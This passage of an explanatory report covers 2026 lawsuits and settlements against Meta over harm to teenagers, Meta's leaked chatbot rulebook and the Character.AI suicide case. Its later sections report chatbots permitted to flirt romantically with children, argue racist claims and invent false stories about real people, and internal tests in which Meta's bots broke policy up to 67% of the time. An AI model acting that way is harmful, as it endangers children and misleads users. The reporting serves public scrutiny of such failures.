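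The bigger limitation is that the study counted connections and did not check whether scientists with industry ties reach conclusions that favour the companies. Industry-funded studies in medicine, tobacco and soft drinks do tend to favour the industry, so it is reasonable to suspect the same here, but the percentage of articles with ties does not measure bias. There was some sign of an effect on topics. Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Research on mental health was about as tied to industry as the rest, so the count gives no evidence that industry money has distorted the science on teenagers in particular. The seven journals also publish only a small part of that science.

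### Whether punishing companies teaches them not to look

A general counsel who watched the cases against Meta could conclude that it is legally safer not to study harm. Suppose two companies run similar apps, but only one surveys its teenage users. It learns that some of them feel worse, and a few years later a lawyer reads the results to a jury. The company that ran no survey may have done more damage, but it has no findings to leak, and its executives can say that they had no idea.

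Some evidence supports this argument. *Mountains of Evidence*, an After Babel article that introduces two catalogues of research on how social media harms adolescents, notes that some of the strongest evidence comes from Meta. Insurance Journal reports that the school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat are mostly less detailed than those against Meta. Meta's size and Haugen's leak may have made it the main target, or the other companies may have behaved better, but they may also have asked their users fewer questions.

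Fear of verdicts can't explain what Meta did with Project Mercury. Meta stopped the project in 2020, a year before Haugen revealed her documents, and juries in New Mexico and California found against the company only in March 2026, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026) recounts. However, bad publicity and the general risk of being sued existed long before the verdicts. If Bak-Coleman and colleagues are right that companies control research to protect their profits, companies would have a reason to avoid studying harm even if courts were lenient.

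Another reply is that critics want to punish Meta for hiding its findings, not for making them. A company that published a bad result and warned its users could hardly be accused of concealment, but publishing can make some other charges easier to prove. A family can also sue over a dangerous design, and a published study is excellent evidence that the company knew about the danger.

Courts can weaken a company's incentive to avoid research. Negligence covers what a company should have known, so one that refused to study an obvious danger may still be liable. But it is hard to show what the missing study would have found. A jury that could easily understand a slide about teenage girls would have to guess at the results of a survey that a lawyer cancelled.

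The most promising answer is to stop letting companies decide whether to look for harm and disclose what they find. Drug makers must test their products, and regulators see the results even when they are bad. Governments have mostly asked social media companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General called on technology companies to share data with independent researchers, according to the Shorenstein Center at Harvard. Meta's record suggests that requests are not enough. It started a project to share data with academics in 2018, but the data it provided was "minuscule and, in some cases, significantly flawed", writes CJR, a journalism review based at Columbia University. Meta also blocked researchers who tried to collect data themselves and disabled some of their accounts.

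Requiring companies to share data creates its own privacy risks, because the data include details of children's private lives. The 2020 election experiment shows that a company and outside scientists can divide the work sensibly, but Meta took part voluntarily, and a company that expects unfavorable findings can decline.

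## What juries found and what Meta's settlement leaves undecided

A company can refuse to publish a study, but in a lawsuit a court can order it to hand over documents and make its executives testify. In 2026, juries that heard such evidence returned three verdicts against Meta, one in Los Angeles and two in New Mexico. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and says it will appeal in New Mexico.

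### Los Angeles: negligent design

Desmarais reports in *Meta and YouTube made addictive products that harmed young people* that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as KGM, testified that she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. Meta blamed her turbulent home life. YouTube argued that it is more like television than a social network, and that she had used it less as she got older. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

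On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed the plaintiff by designing their services negligently. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million to punish the companies, with Meta to pay 70%. According to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, the jurors voted 10 to 2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users.

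Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and an honest company can be negligent. A carmaker that never tested its brakes would be negligent even if everyone there believed the brakes were fine. So the finding about design does not prove that Meta deceived anyone.

The finding about warnings comes closer, because a company that knows of a danger and keeps quiet is withholding information its users need. But under California's standard instruction, jurors decide whether a company knew, or reasonably should have known, of the danger. News reports say the jurors thought the companies knew, but they could have found against the companies without agreeing on that.

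To add the second $3 million, the jurors had to find "malice, oppression or fraud". California requires clear and convincing evidence for this, a higher standard than usual in a civil case. Any one of the three was enough, and malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety without making a false statement, so the award doesn't show that the jurors found fraud. One juror told reporters that Mark Zuckerberg's testimony did not "sit well" with the jury, which suggests some distrust of him but is little evidence of what the jurors thought he knew.

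The verdict also concerns one woman with a difficult history, so it can't settle whether Instagram harms teenagers in general. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. Eric Goldman, the law professor who doubts that social media caused the woman's problems, told ABA Journal that higher courts might reduce or overturn the 2026 verdicts.

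In April the highest court in Massachusetts accepted the legal theory behind such cases, ruling that Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over their users' posts, does not automatically block claims about a platform's own design. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) calls the ruling the first of its kind, though courts in California don't have to follow it.

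### New Mexico: children's safety

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. Undercover state investigators had gathered evidence that people were using Meta's platforms to prey on children. *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the jurors decided Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. They also found its trade practices "unconscionable", which Desmarais explains as taking unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience.

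This verdict is the closest any jury has come to finding that Meta concealed harm as tobacco companies did. Nobody disputes that sexual exploitation is a serious harm, and the jurors found that Meta knew about it and hid what it knew. They reached that conclusion without having to settle the scientific argument over screen time and depression.

The jurors may have gone further. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the same verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. This description is hard to weigh because the jurors, unlike Judge Kessler in the tobacco case, gave no written reasons. Meta replied that it had been "transparent about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors".

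In August, after a second phase without the jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people. He ruled that the company had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The two sums total $942 million, or about six days of Meta's 2025 profit.

Biedscheid refused some of what the state wanted. He said that federal children's privacy law prevented him from making Meta verify the ages of children under 13, since the company would have to collect their personal data. He also thought it unfair to order age checks for Meta and not for its competitors. Instead, Meta must try to develop a model that predicts which users are under 13, and ask those it believes are for proof of age.

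### New Mexico: privacy

The other New Mexico case was about Facebook's promises to its users, mainly on privacy, rather than teenagers' mental health. The state sued in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. In September 2026, jurors found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

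The jurors counted nearly 44 million violations of the state's consumer protection law. That is about 1.7 million for each statement, so the number presumably reflects how many people the statements could have misled. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew cut this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

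The judge gave written reasons, which makes this the best-documented finding of deceit against Meta. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that he called the deception intentional. Many of the 26 statements, which spanned more than 11 years, came from Zuckerberg or Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer. The judge found that Facebook went on making promises after employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. After the scandal, for example, it promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands. He also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

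The judges in the tobacco case were willing to infer knowledge from this pattern. Losing control of personal data can hurt people, but that harm is hard to compare with lung cancer. The verdict makes it harder to assume that Meta's executives would never knowingly mislead the public, but it is not evidence that they did so about teenagers.

Meta won part of the case. Schuettler reports that the jurors rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about Covid-19. But Law360 lists hate speech and misinformation among the subjects of the 26 lies, so the jurors may have accepted some of the state's claims about content and rejected others.

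Meta says the penalty is unconstitutionally large and that New Mexico never showed that any resident saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. A higher court could agree that the penalty is too large and reduce it without reconsidering whether Meta lied. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years, while interest accrues at about $10.3 million a day. Mathew has not yet decided whether to appoint an independent monitor.

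### Trials that ended before a verdict

Two more juries heard the accusation that Meta had hidden what it knew about teenagers' mental health, but the settlement came before either reached a verdict. Tennessee's attorney general told jurors in July 2026 that Meta's employees had learned of the harm from the company's own research but that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. Meta's first defence witness, the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm, testified that protecting children also protects profits (Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*).

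The federal trial in Oakland, California, lasted about a week. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first on behalf of a larger group of states. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit before safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending its record, and the Associated Press reports that Zuckerberg was expected to testify too.

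The states' complaint gives an idea of what those jurors might have had to weigh. Washington's attorney general at the time, Bob Ferguson, summarised it in Daily Fly's *AG Ferguson statement on unsealed federal complaint against Meta*. One allegation concerns filters that make people in photographs look as though they have had cosmetic surgery. Meta consulted 21 independent experts, who warned that the filters could severely affect both users and viewers, and that children and people with a history of eating disorders or mental illness were especially vulnerable.

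Instagram's head of public policy told Zuckerberg that the experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". According to the complaint, Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting on the subject and then vetoed a proposal to ban the filters, calling the concerns "paternalistic". The vice president of product design accepted the decision but wrote back, "I don’t think it’s the right call given the risks".

If the states quoted these messages fairly, the messages are better evidence of what Zuckerberg knew than the leaked slides, because colleagues warned him directly. Calling a ban paternalistic means arguing that people should be free to decide for themselves, not denying the harm. That argument is weak when applied to 13-year-olds, and weaker still if nobody tells them what the experts said. But the experts were giving an opinion and had not measured the effect of the filters, and a company can permit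 a risky feature without lying about it.

Another message may matter more to whether Meta concealed harm. In April 2019 Meta's vice president of research told Zuckerberg by email that there was growing scientific evidence that Facebook's average effect on well-being was "slightly negative". Two years later Zuckerberg told Congress about research showing benefits. The email makes it less likely that he was unaware of the evidence of harm. But the vice president was asking for money for well-being projects, a request the company's leaders refused, and so had a reason to stress the bad news. Academics had also published similar evidence by then.

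Ferguson's summary also covers notifications. A vice president of analytics wrote that "we have abused the notifications channel as a company", and an internal presentation in June 2018 proposed sending fewer notifications to curb problematic use. The states chose all these excerpts, and because they settled, no jury in their case will decide what the messages mean.

Individual plaintiffs have mostly settled as well. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that after the first Los Angeles verdict, the next two teenagers whose cases courts had chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, began in late October. Meta settled with one plaintiff just before it started and with the other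 after two days of jury selection. Snap, the last company left, settled a few days later, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

No company won outright before a jury in any of these cases, but the few verdicts so far are a poor guide to the thousands of suits still pending. Companies have good reason to settle cases they expect to lose, and plaintiffs may drop claims because the evidence is weak.

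### What Meta agreed to

The August 2026 settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Texas made a separate deal, and New Mexico and Florida have not settled.

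Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland approved the deal for the 29 states in her case on the day the states announced it. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she raised concerns at the hearing about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege. Massachusetts, which had sued in its own courts, still had to ask a judge there for approval.

Users under 18 will get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta will stop showing them how many likes a post has and will ban the cosmetic surgery filters that Zuckerberg allegedly refused to ban. If the three rival platforms accept comparable terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The settlement leaves the endless feed in place, as Stanford researcher Jennifer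 King points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

Meta also accepted a court order against false or misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Consumer protection law already prohibited such statements, but the order should make enforcement faster because a state that finds a violation can return to the same judge instead of filing a new lawsuit.

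Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said when he announced the deal that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public", but the states had not proved that accusation. Meta had told the court that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts considered that figure unlikely or even impossible, but even a company that believed itself innocent might have paid a great deal to avoid a much smaller risk.

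### Comparison with the tobacco settlement

Massachusetts' attorney general calls the deal the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco agreements of the 1990s. The main terms compare as follows:

| | Tobacco, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies paying | The four largest US cigarette makers | Meta alone |
| Money | At least $206 billion over the first 25 years | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |
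| Admission of wrongdoing | None | None |
| Restrictions | Limits on marketing | Limits on design and use for under-18s |
| Internal evidence | A public archive, fed by this and other lawsuits, of more than 19 million documents | An auditor with access to internal data and documents, whose reports are apparently confidential |

The cigarette makers together agreed to pay an average of about $8 billion a year, in dollars that bought much more than today's. Meta will pay between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion a year, which is two or three days of its 2025 revenue. But the settlement with Meta places more restrictions on the product itself. The 1998 agreement changed how companies could advertise cigarettes, but it didn't limit how many a person could smoke in a day.

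The difference in documents matters most to anyone trying to find out what the companies knew. The 1998 agreement required the cigarette makers to put documents from the lawsuits on public websites at their own expense. Historians could then read whole memoranda, compare companies and check whether lawyers had quoted the documents fairly.

Meta's auditor will have access to staff, raw data and internal communications, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, though the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor's job is to check whether Meta keeps its promises from now on, not to establish what its executives knew in 2019. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential,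 so parents are unlikely to see the data. Children's privacy is a good reason to withhold the raw data, but not to withhold a summary of how many teenagers the new limits protect and whether those teenagers feel any better.

More of Meta's older documents may still come out through other lawsuits, as they did in October 2026. The settlement leaves open the claims of school districts and individuals, who can demand documents and question executives under oath. But those plaintiffs can settle too, and a family that needs money for a child's treatment has little reason to hold out until documents are released.

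## Meta's internal rules for chatbot conversations with children

Reporting, as well as lawsuits, has made Meta's internal papers public. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz, one of the reporters behind the Wall Street Journal's 2021 article on Instagram and teenage girls, obtained the rulebook for Meta's chatbots. His Reuters story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), revealed that Meta had marked "romantic or sensual" conversations with children as acceptable.

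The rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. ("GenAI" means generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures.) It covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including some that play characters. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist.

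### How a rulebook shapes a chatbot

Meta wrote the rules for the employees and contractors who built and trained its chatbots. A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, after which it can produce almost anything people write, including flirtation and abuse. The company then trains it further, typically by having people grade or compare its answers and making the kind they prefer more likely. Graders will contradict one another unless they share written standards, preferably with examples. The same standards can guide the engineers who build filters and the testers who look for failures. In an October 2023 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Meta (2023) wrote that it was training its models on "safety and responsibility guidelines" and using software to filter out harmful answers before users saw them.

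Because Meta's rulebook marked flirtation "acceptable", training could leave it uncorrected. If a chatbot flirted with a child and the grader found a similar example listed as acceptable, the grader would have no reason to mark the answer down, so the chatbot wouldn't learn to stop. A tester using the same rules would have no failure to report. The rulebook did not instruct chatbots to flirt, and Meta's staff noted in it that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

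It is not publicly known how closely Meta's graders and testers followed the document. Still, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called documents like this some of the best documentation of how AI systems are likely to behave. He understood why Meta kept it confidential but found the secrecy frustrating.

### Where the rules drew the line

The full Reuters story describes many of the examples. Global News published it in Canada as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. DeepLearning.AI's article *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another limit on chatbots' conversations with children.

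| Subject | What a chatbot could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | Talk romantically or sensually, and praise a child's attractiveness | Describe sexual actions in role-play, or describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | Argue on request that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Use hate speech in other cases |
| False information | Invent a story that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, if it says the story is untrue | Give definitive medical, legal or financial advice |
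| Violent pictures | Show a boy punching a girl | Show one small girl impaling another |

In one example, the rules allowed a chatbot to make admiring remarks to an eight-year-old about the child's body. This is disturbing, and it is also odd, because Meta had told Markey that only people aged 13 and over could use its AI features. A company can reasonably plan for younger children, since many of them lie about their age. But if Meta expected an eight-year-old to use the chatbot, the obvious rule was to end the conversation.

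The limit on describing children as sexually desirable mentions only children under 13. The quoted wording doesn't specify what a chatbot could say about a 15-year-old.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta allowed some of this material, such as the passage on race. She told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling content is different from the platform producing it.

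### Error or policy

Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

Reviewers may have approved the passage about the eight-year-old by mistake. Few people read 200 pages closely, and some reviewers may check only the part that concerns their own department. A lawyer might have studied the section on public figures and skipped the one on children. The approvals therefore don't prove that the chief ethicist read the passage and thought it was fine.

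A simple mistake is less likely, though, because the passages put an example of acceptable talk next to an example of talk that went too far. This suggests that the drafters had thought about where to put the limit. Meta also disowned only some of the document. Stone said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and Meta declined to comment on the ones about race and the British royal. If the document had been a bad draft that slipped through, Meta could have withdrawn all of it.

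Meta probably also had a stricter written policy, as Stone said, even though it contradicted the permissive one. But the people who trained the chatbots had the permissive policy, which presumably had more influence on what children saw.

### What Meta had heard before

Two years earlier, in September 2023, Senator Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg urging him to pause the release of any chatbots until Meta understood how they would affect young users (Markey, 2023). His main worries were privacy, manipulative advertising and features that would keep children online for longer. He did not predict sexual conversations, so the letter is weak evidence that Meta knew about that danger.

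In Meta's reply, Kevin Martin, the company's vice president for North American policy, wrote that it was "routinely testing and retraining" its models to keep them suitable for everyone aged 13 and older. He promised that Meta would notify parents when a teenager first talked to one of its AIs. Markey had also asked whether Meta had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. Martin listed safety features and consultations with experts, but did not say whether any such research existed.

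Within months, Meta's safety staff objected to what the company was building. Their emails became public in January 2026, when New Mexico filed them in its lawsuit over children's safety. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another reprint of a Reuters story, quotes several. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that play characters under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that her staff should push to block them because "it sexualizes minors".

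Sinha and Davis were discussing adults who talk to a childlike character, which is a different problem from a chatbot flirting with a real child. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, addressed the second problem. He feared that teenagers might use Meta's AI companions mainly for sexual conversations and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". Judging by this quote, he was at least partly worried about Meta's reputation, but he clearly saw the risk.

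The evidence about Zuckerberg is less direct, because the filing included nothing he wrote. According to one employee, he wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. A summary of a February 2024 meeting recorded that he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed", although the example given was racier talk for adults. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" and that the AI group's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. In the same exchange, employees discussed work on romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

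Stone accused New Mexico of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits. He has a point, and Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also reports both sides of Zuckerberg's position. But the limits do little to support Meta's claim of error. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to rule out explicit talk with younger teenagers, while his staff were building romantic chatbots for minors. The rulebook set roughly the same limit, allowing romance but forbidding descriptions of sexual acts. None of the published messages shows that he saw the rulebook or that its writers were following his wishes. Even so, the resemblance makes it harder to believe that a stray example got into the document by accident.

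In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age, and that some played sexualised underage characters. Fast Company found that some of Meta's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. After April, Meta had good reason to check its instructions to trainers, but the passages were still in the rulebook four months later, which makes the explanation that they were an unnoticed error rather weak.

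### Tests of Meta's own

Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), testified for New Mexico in its trial against Meta in February 2026. He said internal documents showed that Meta had released its chatbots without proper testing, according to Hughes (2026) in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*. NYU says in *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* that he cited internal tests in which the chatbots violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time.

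"Up to" means that 67% was the worst result, not the average. Companies often run such tests by having people try to provoke bad answers, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of children's conversations went wrong. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), published the day McCoy testified, seems to describe the same results. If so, Meta found the failures in a product that children could not yet use, which is what testing is for. The failures would count against Meta much more if it had released the product without fixing it, or if chatbots already in use had the same weakness.

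The jury found against Meta the following month, but the reported findings concern its platforms in general and don't single out the chatbots.

### Official inquiries

The day after the Reuters story, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he told Zuckerberg that he wanted to find out whether the chatbots enabled the exploitation of children and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He ordered the company to preserve its records and produce them by September 19.

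Hawley asked for every draft and final version of the standards, the safety reviews, anything prepared for senior leaders, and papers showing who had decided to change the rules, when and why. A full set of drafts could largely settle whether the passages were a mistake. Meta's account would be more credible if someone added them late and nobody commented, but it would no longer be credible if lawyers argued over the wording and kept it.

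Markey, a Democrat, wrote again three weeks later, asking Meta for a copy of the document and whether its red team, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had used it (Markey, 2025). He also asked again about research on young users, a question he said the company had ignored in 2023. He concluded that Meta was either hiding such research or not doing any. There are other possibilities, such as a study still under way, but Meta would probably have mentioned any favorable results.

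Before the trial, New Mexico complained that Meta had refused to hand over all its chatbot records, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. The state also wanted testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who says the company's lawyers interfered with research on young people's safety. Meta's lawyers replied that the records and the testimony were irrelevant and went beyond what the court had ordered. Companies often make that argument in lawsuits, sometimes with good reason, so Meta's objection is weak evidence of what the records contain.

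Lawmakers had also begun to write new rules. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that California now requires chatbot operators to have procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The state also requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. U.S. senators from both parties introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

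### The rules for teenagers in late 2026

Meta has tightened its rules considerably since the leak. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (October 2025), Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of AI characters, about subjects such as sports and hobbies but not romance. They also promised that parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with the characters, a control close to the one that Meta's employees said Zuckerberg had rejected in early 2024.

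Before that control arrived, Meta withdrew the characters from teenagers worldwide, though adults can still use them. It announced the pause on January 23, 2026, in an update to the October post, days before the New Mexico trial was due to start (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*). Meta said it was building a better version. By July, it had not updated the post to say the characters were back.

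The pause came 28 months after Markey first asked for one, and it is narrower than he wanted. Teenagers can still use the Meta AI assistant, which the leaked rulebook also covered. Meta aims to keep the assistant from giving teenagers answers that would seem out of place in a film for viewers aged 13 and over. Parents understand that standard, but it fits chatbots poorly. A film for teenagers can include a love story without harming anyone, but a chatbot can flirt directly with a 13-year-old. Meta itself says that social media and films differ in many ways, and that the American film industry's ratings body has not endorsed its settings.

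Since April 2026, parents who supervise a teenager's account have been able to see which subjects the teenager raised with Meta AI in the past week, but not the conversations themselves. For example, they can find "mental health" under the broad heading "Health and Wellbeing", according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). In July the company said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports that Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app in October and added a stricter setting that parents can choose. Hiding the full conversations is a sensible compromise, because a teenager who fears being read may not ask for help. But these tools work only if parents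 turn them on.

Many protections depend on knowing who is a teenager. Meta uses AI to guess users' ages and is now extending the system worldwide. According to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026), anyone the system judges to be between 13 and 17 will get a teen account, even if they signed up as an adult. A 14-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult may still get the adult version.

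Meta declined Reuters' request for the revised rulebook in 2025, so parents have to take much of this on trust. The company's public announcements describe its aims but don't give the specific limits its staff had set, as the leaked document did.

### A hidden permission and a hidden finding

Most of the accusations against Meta are that it hid what it had learned about its product's effects. The rulebook instead records a private decision to let a product do something that most parents would have objected to. People can dispute whether the company's researchers were right about a finding, such as the results of the Instagram surveys, but a company can hardly be unsure whether it has permitted something. The permission doesn't show that anybody was hurt, or how often a chatbot did what the rules allowed.

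Tobacco companies suppressed research on addiction. They also designed cigarettes to sustain addiction and falsely denied doing so. Meta's chatbot rules are more like those design decisions than like the suppressed research. But cigarette makers wanted smokers to be addicted, while nothing published so far suggests that Meta wanted its chatbots to flirt with eight-year-olds.

Knowledge is the easiest of the four tests to satisfy. Several departments had approved the rules, and senior safety staff had warned about sexualised chatbots from early 2024. Clegg's email shows that concern about teenagers had reached the top of the company, although it isn't clear whether he or Zuckerberg saw the passages about children.

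Meta's public statements also did not match its rules. It told parents and a senator that it was working to make its chatbots suitable for teenagers, without indicating that it considered romantic talk with children acceptable. Reuters did not report when Meta adopted the passages, so the mismatch may not have existed when Martin wrote to Markey in October 2023. It did exist by August 2025, when Stone cited clear policies against sexualising children just after Meta had deleted a written rule allowing its chatbots to flirt with them.

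The evidence that Meta withheld information is mixed. Companies ordinarily keep training manuals confidential, and Meta admitted that the leaked copy was genuine, which the cigarette makers might not have done. But it changed the passages only when a reporter asked about them, and then refused to show anyone the new version. Outsiders could investigate the chatbots more easily than the Instagram research, because anybody could open an account and see what a chatbot would say. The Wall Street Journal discovered the behaviour that way before Reuters obtained the rules.

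Harm is the hardest test to judge. An adult who talked romantically to an eight-year-old would alarm any parent, partly because such talk can be a step towards abuse. A chatbot can't meet the child, which removes the worst danger, but she might learn from it that adults normally speak to her this way. That would be a serious harm and is reasonable to fear, but the documents made public so far don't identify a child who was injured in this way or show how many had such conversations. In a Common Sense Media survey that Markey cites, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, but that covers every company's products and every kind of conversation. Meta could probably make a much better estimate of how many children had romantic conversations from its own chat records. If it has already done so and kept the result private, it has hidden that finding as well as the rule that allowed the conversations.

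## What chatbot makers knew about risks to vulnerable users

Other chatbot makers have chat records like Meta's. Families of young people who died have sued Character.AI, Google and OpenAI, partly over what the companies could have learned from those records. Most of what the families say the companies knew has not been proven. The companies have admitted a few of the facts, but no court appears to have decided what anyone at these companies knew.

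### What Google and Character.AI's founders allegedly knew

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida schoolboy, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people chat with characters generated by a language model. He became deeply attached to one based on the television series Game of Thrones, and he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked.

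Garcia argued in her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), that Google and the founders knew of the danger before the app existed. De Freitas had led the team behind Google's early chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. According to press reports that Garcia cites, Google refused to launch Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, and later declined to add the technology to Google Assistant. The two founders left Google in November 2021 and launched Character.AI in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

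Garcia had less support for her most serious claims. She alleged that several sources had warned the founders not to release such products to consumers, and that both the founders and Google understood that the men would have to leave the company to get around its rules. She made both claims "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think are true but can't yet prove.

Shazeer said at a conference in 2023 that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", according to Futurism's *Bureaucracy Case Study*. The remark shows that he was impatient with Google's caution. But brand risk usually means embarrassment, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, so the remark doesn't show that he expected a child to be hurt.

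Some Google staff feared that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" a language model produced, because people naturally assume that someone is behind the words. That fear was closer to what allegedly happened to Setzer. The founders argued in court that they were not personally involved in whatever caused the alleged harm, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app.

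### The ruling and the settlement

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go ahead. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so her order was not a finding against the companies.

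Garcia's claim against Google is the most relevant to what the companies knew. She accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI. That claim requires "actual knowledge" of the wrongdoing, a stricter standard than in the tobacco case, where recklessness about the truth was enough. Conway decided that Garcia's account of Google's internal reports, if true, could support a plausible inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. The reports Garcia described were about LaMDA. At trial she would have had to prove that they existed, that they described the flaw that harmed her son, and that Character.AI's model had the same flaw.

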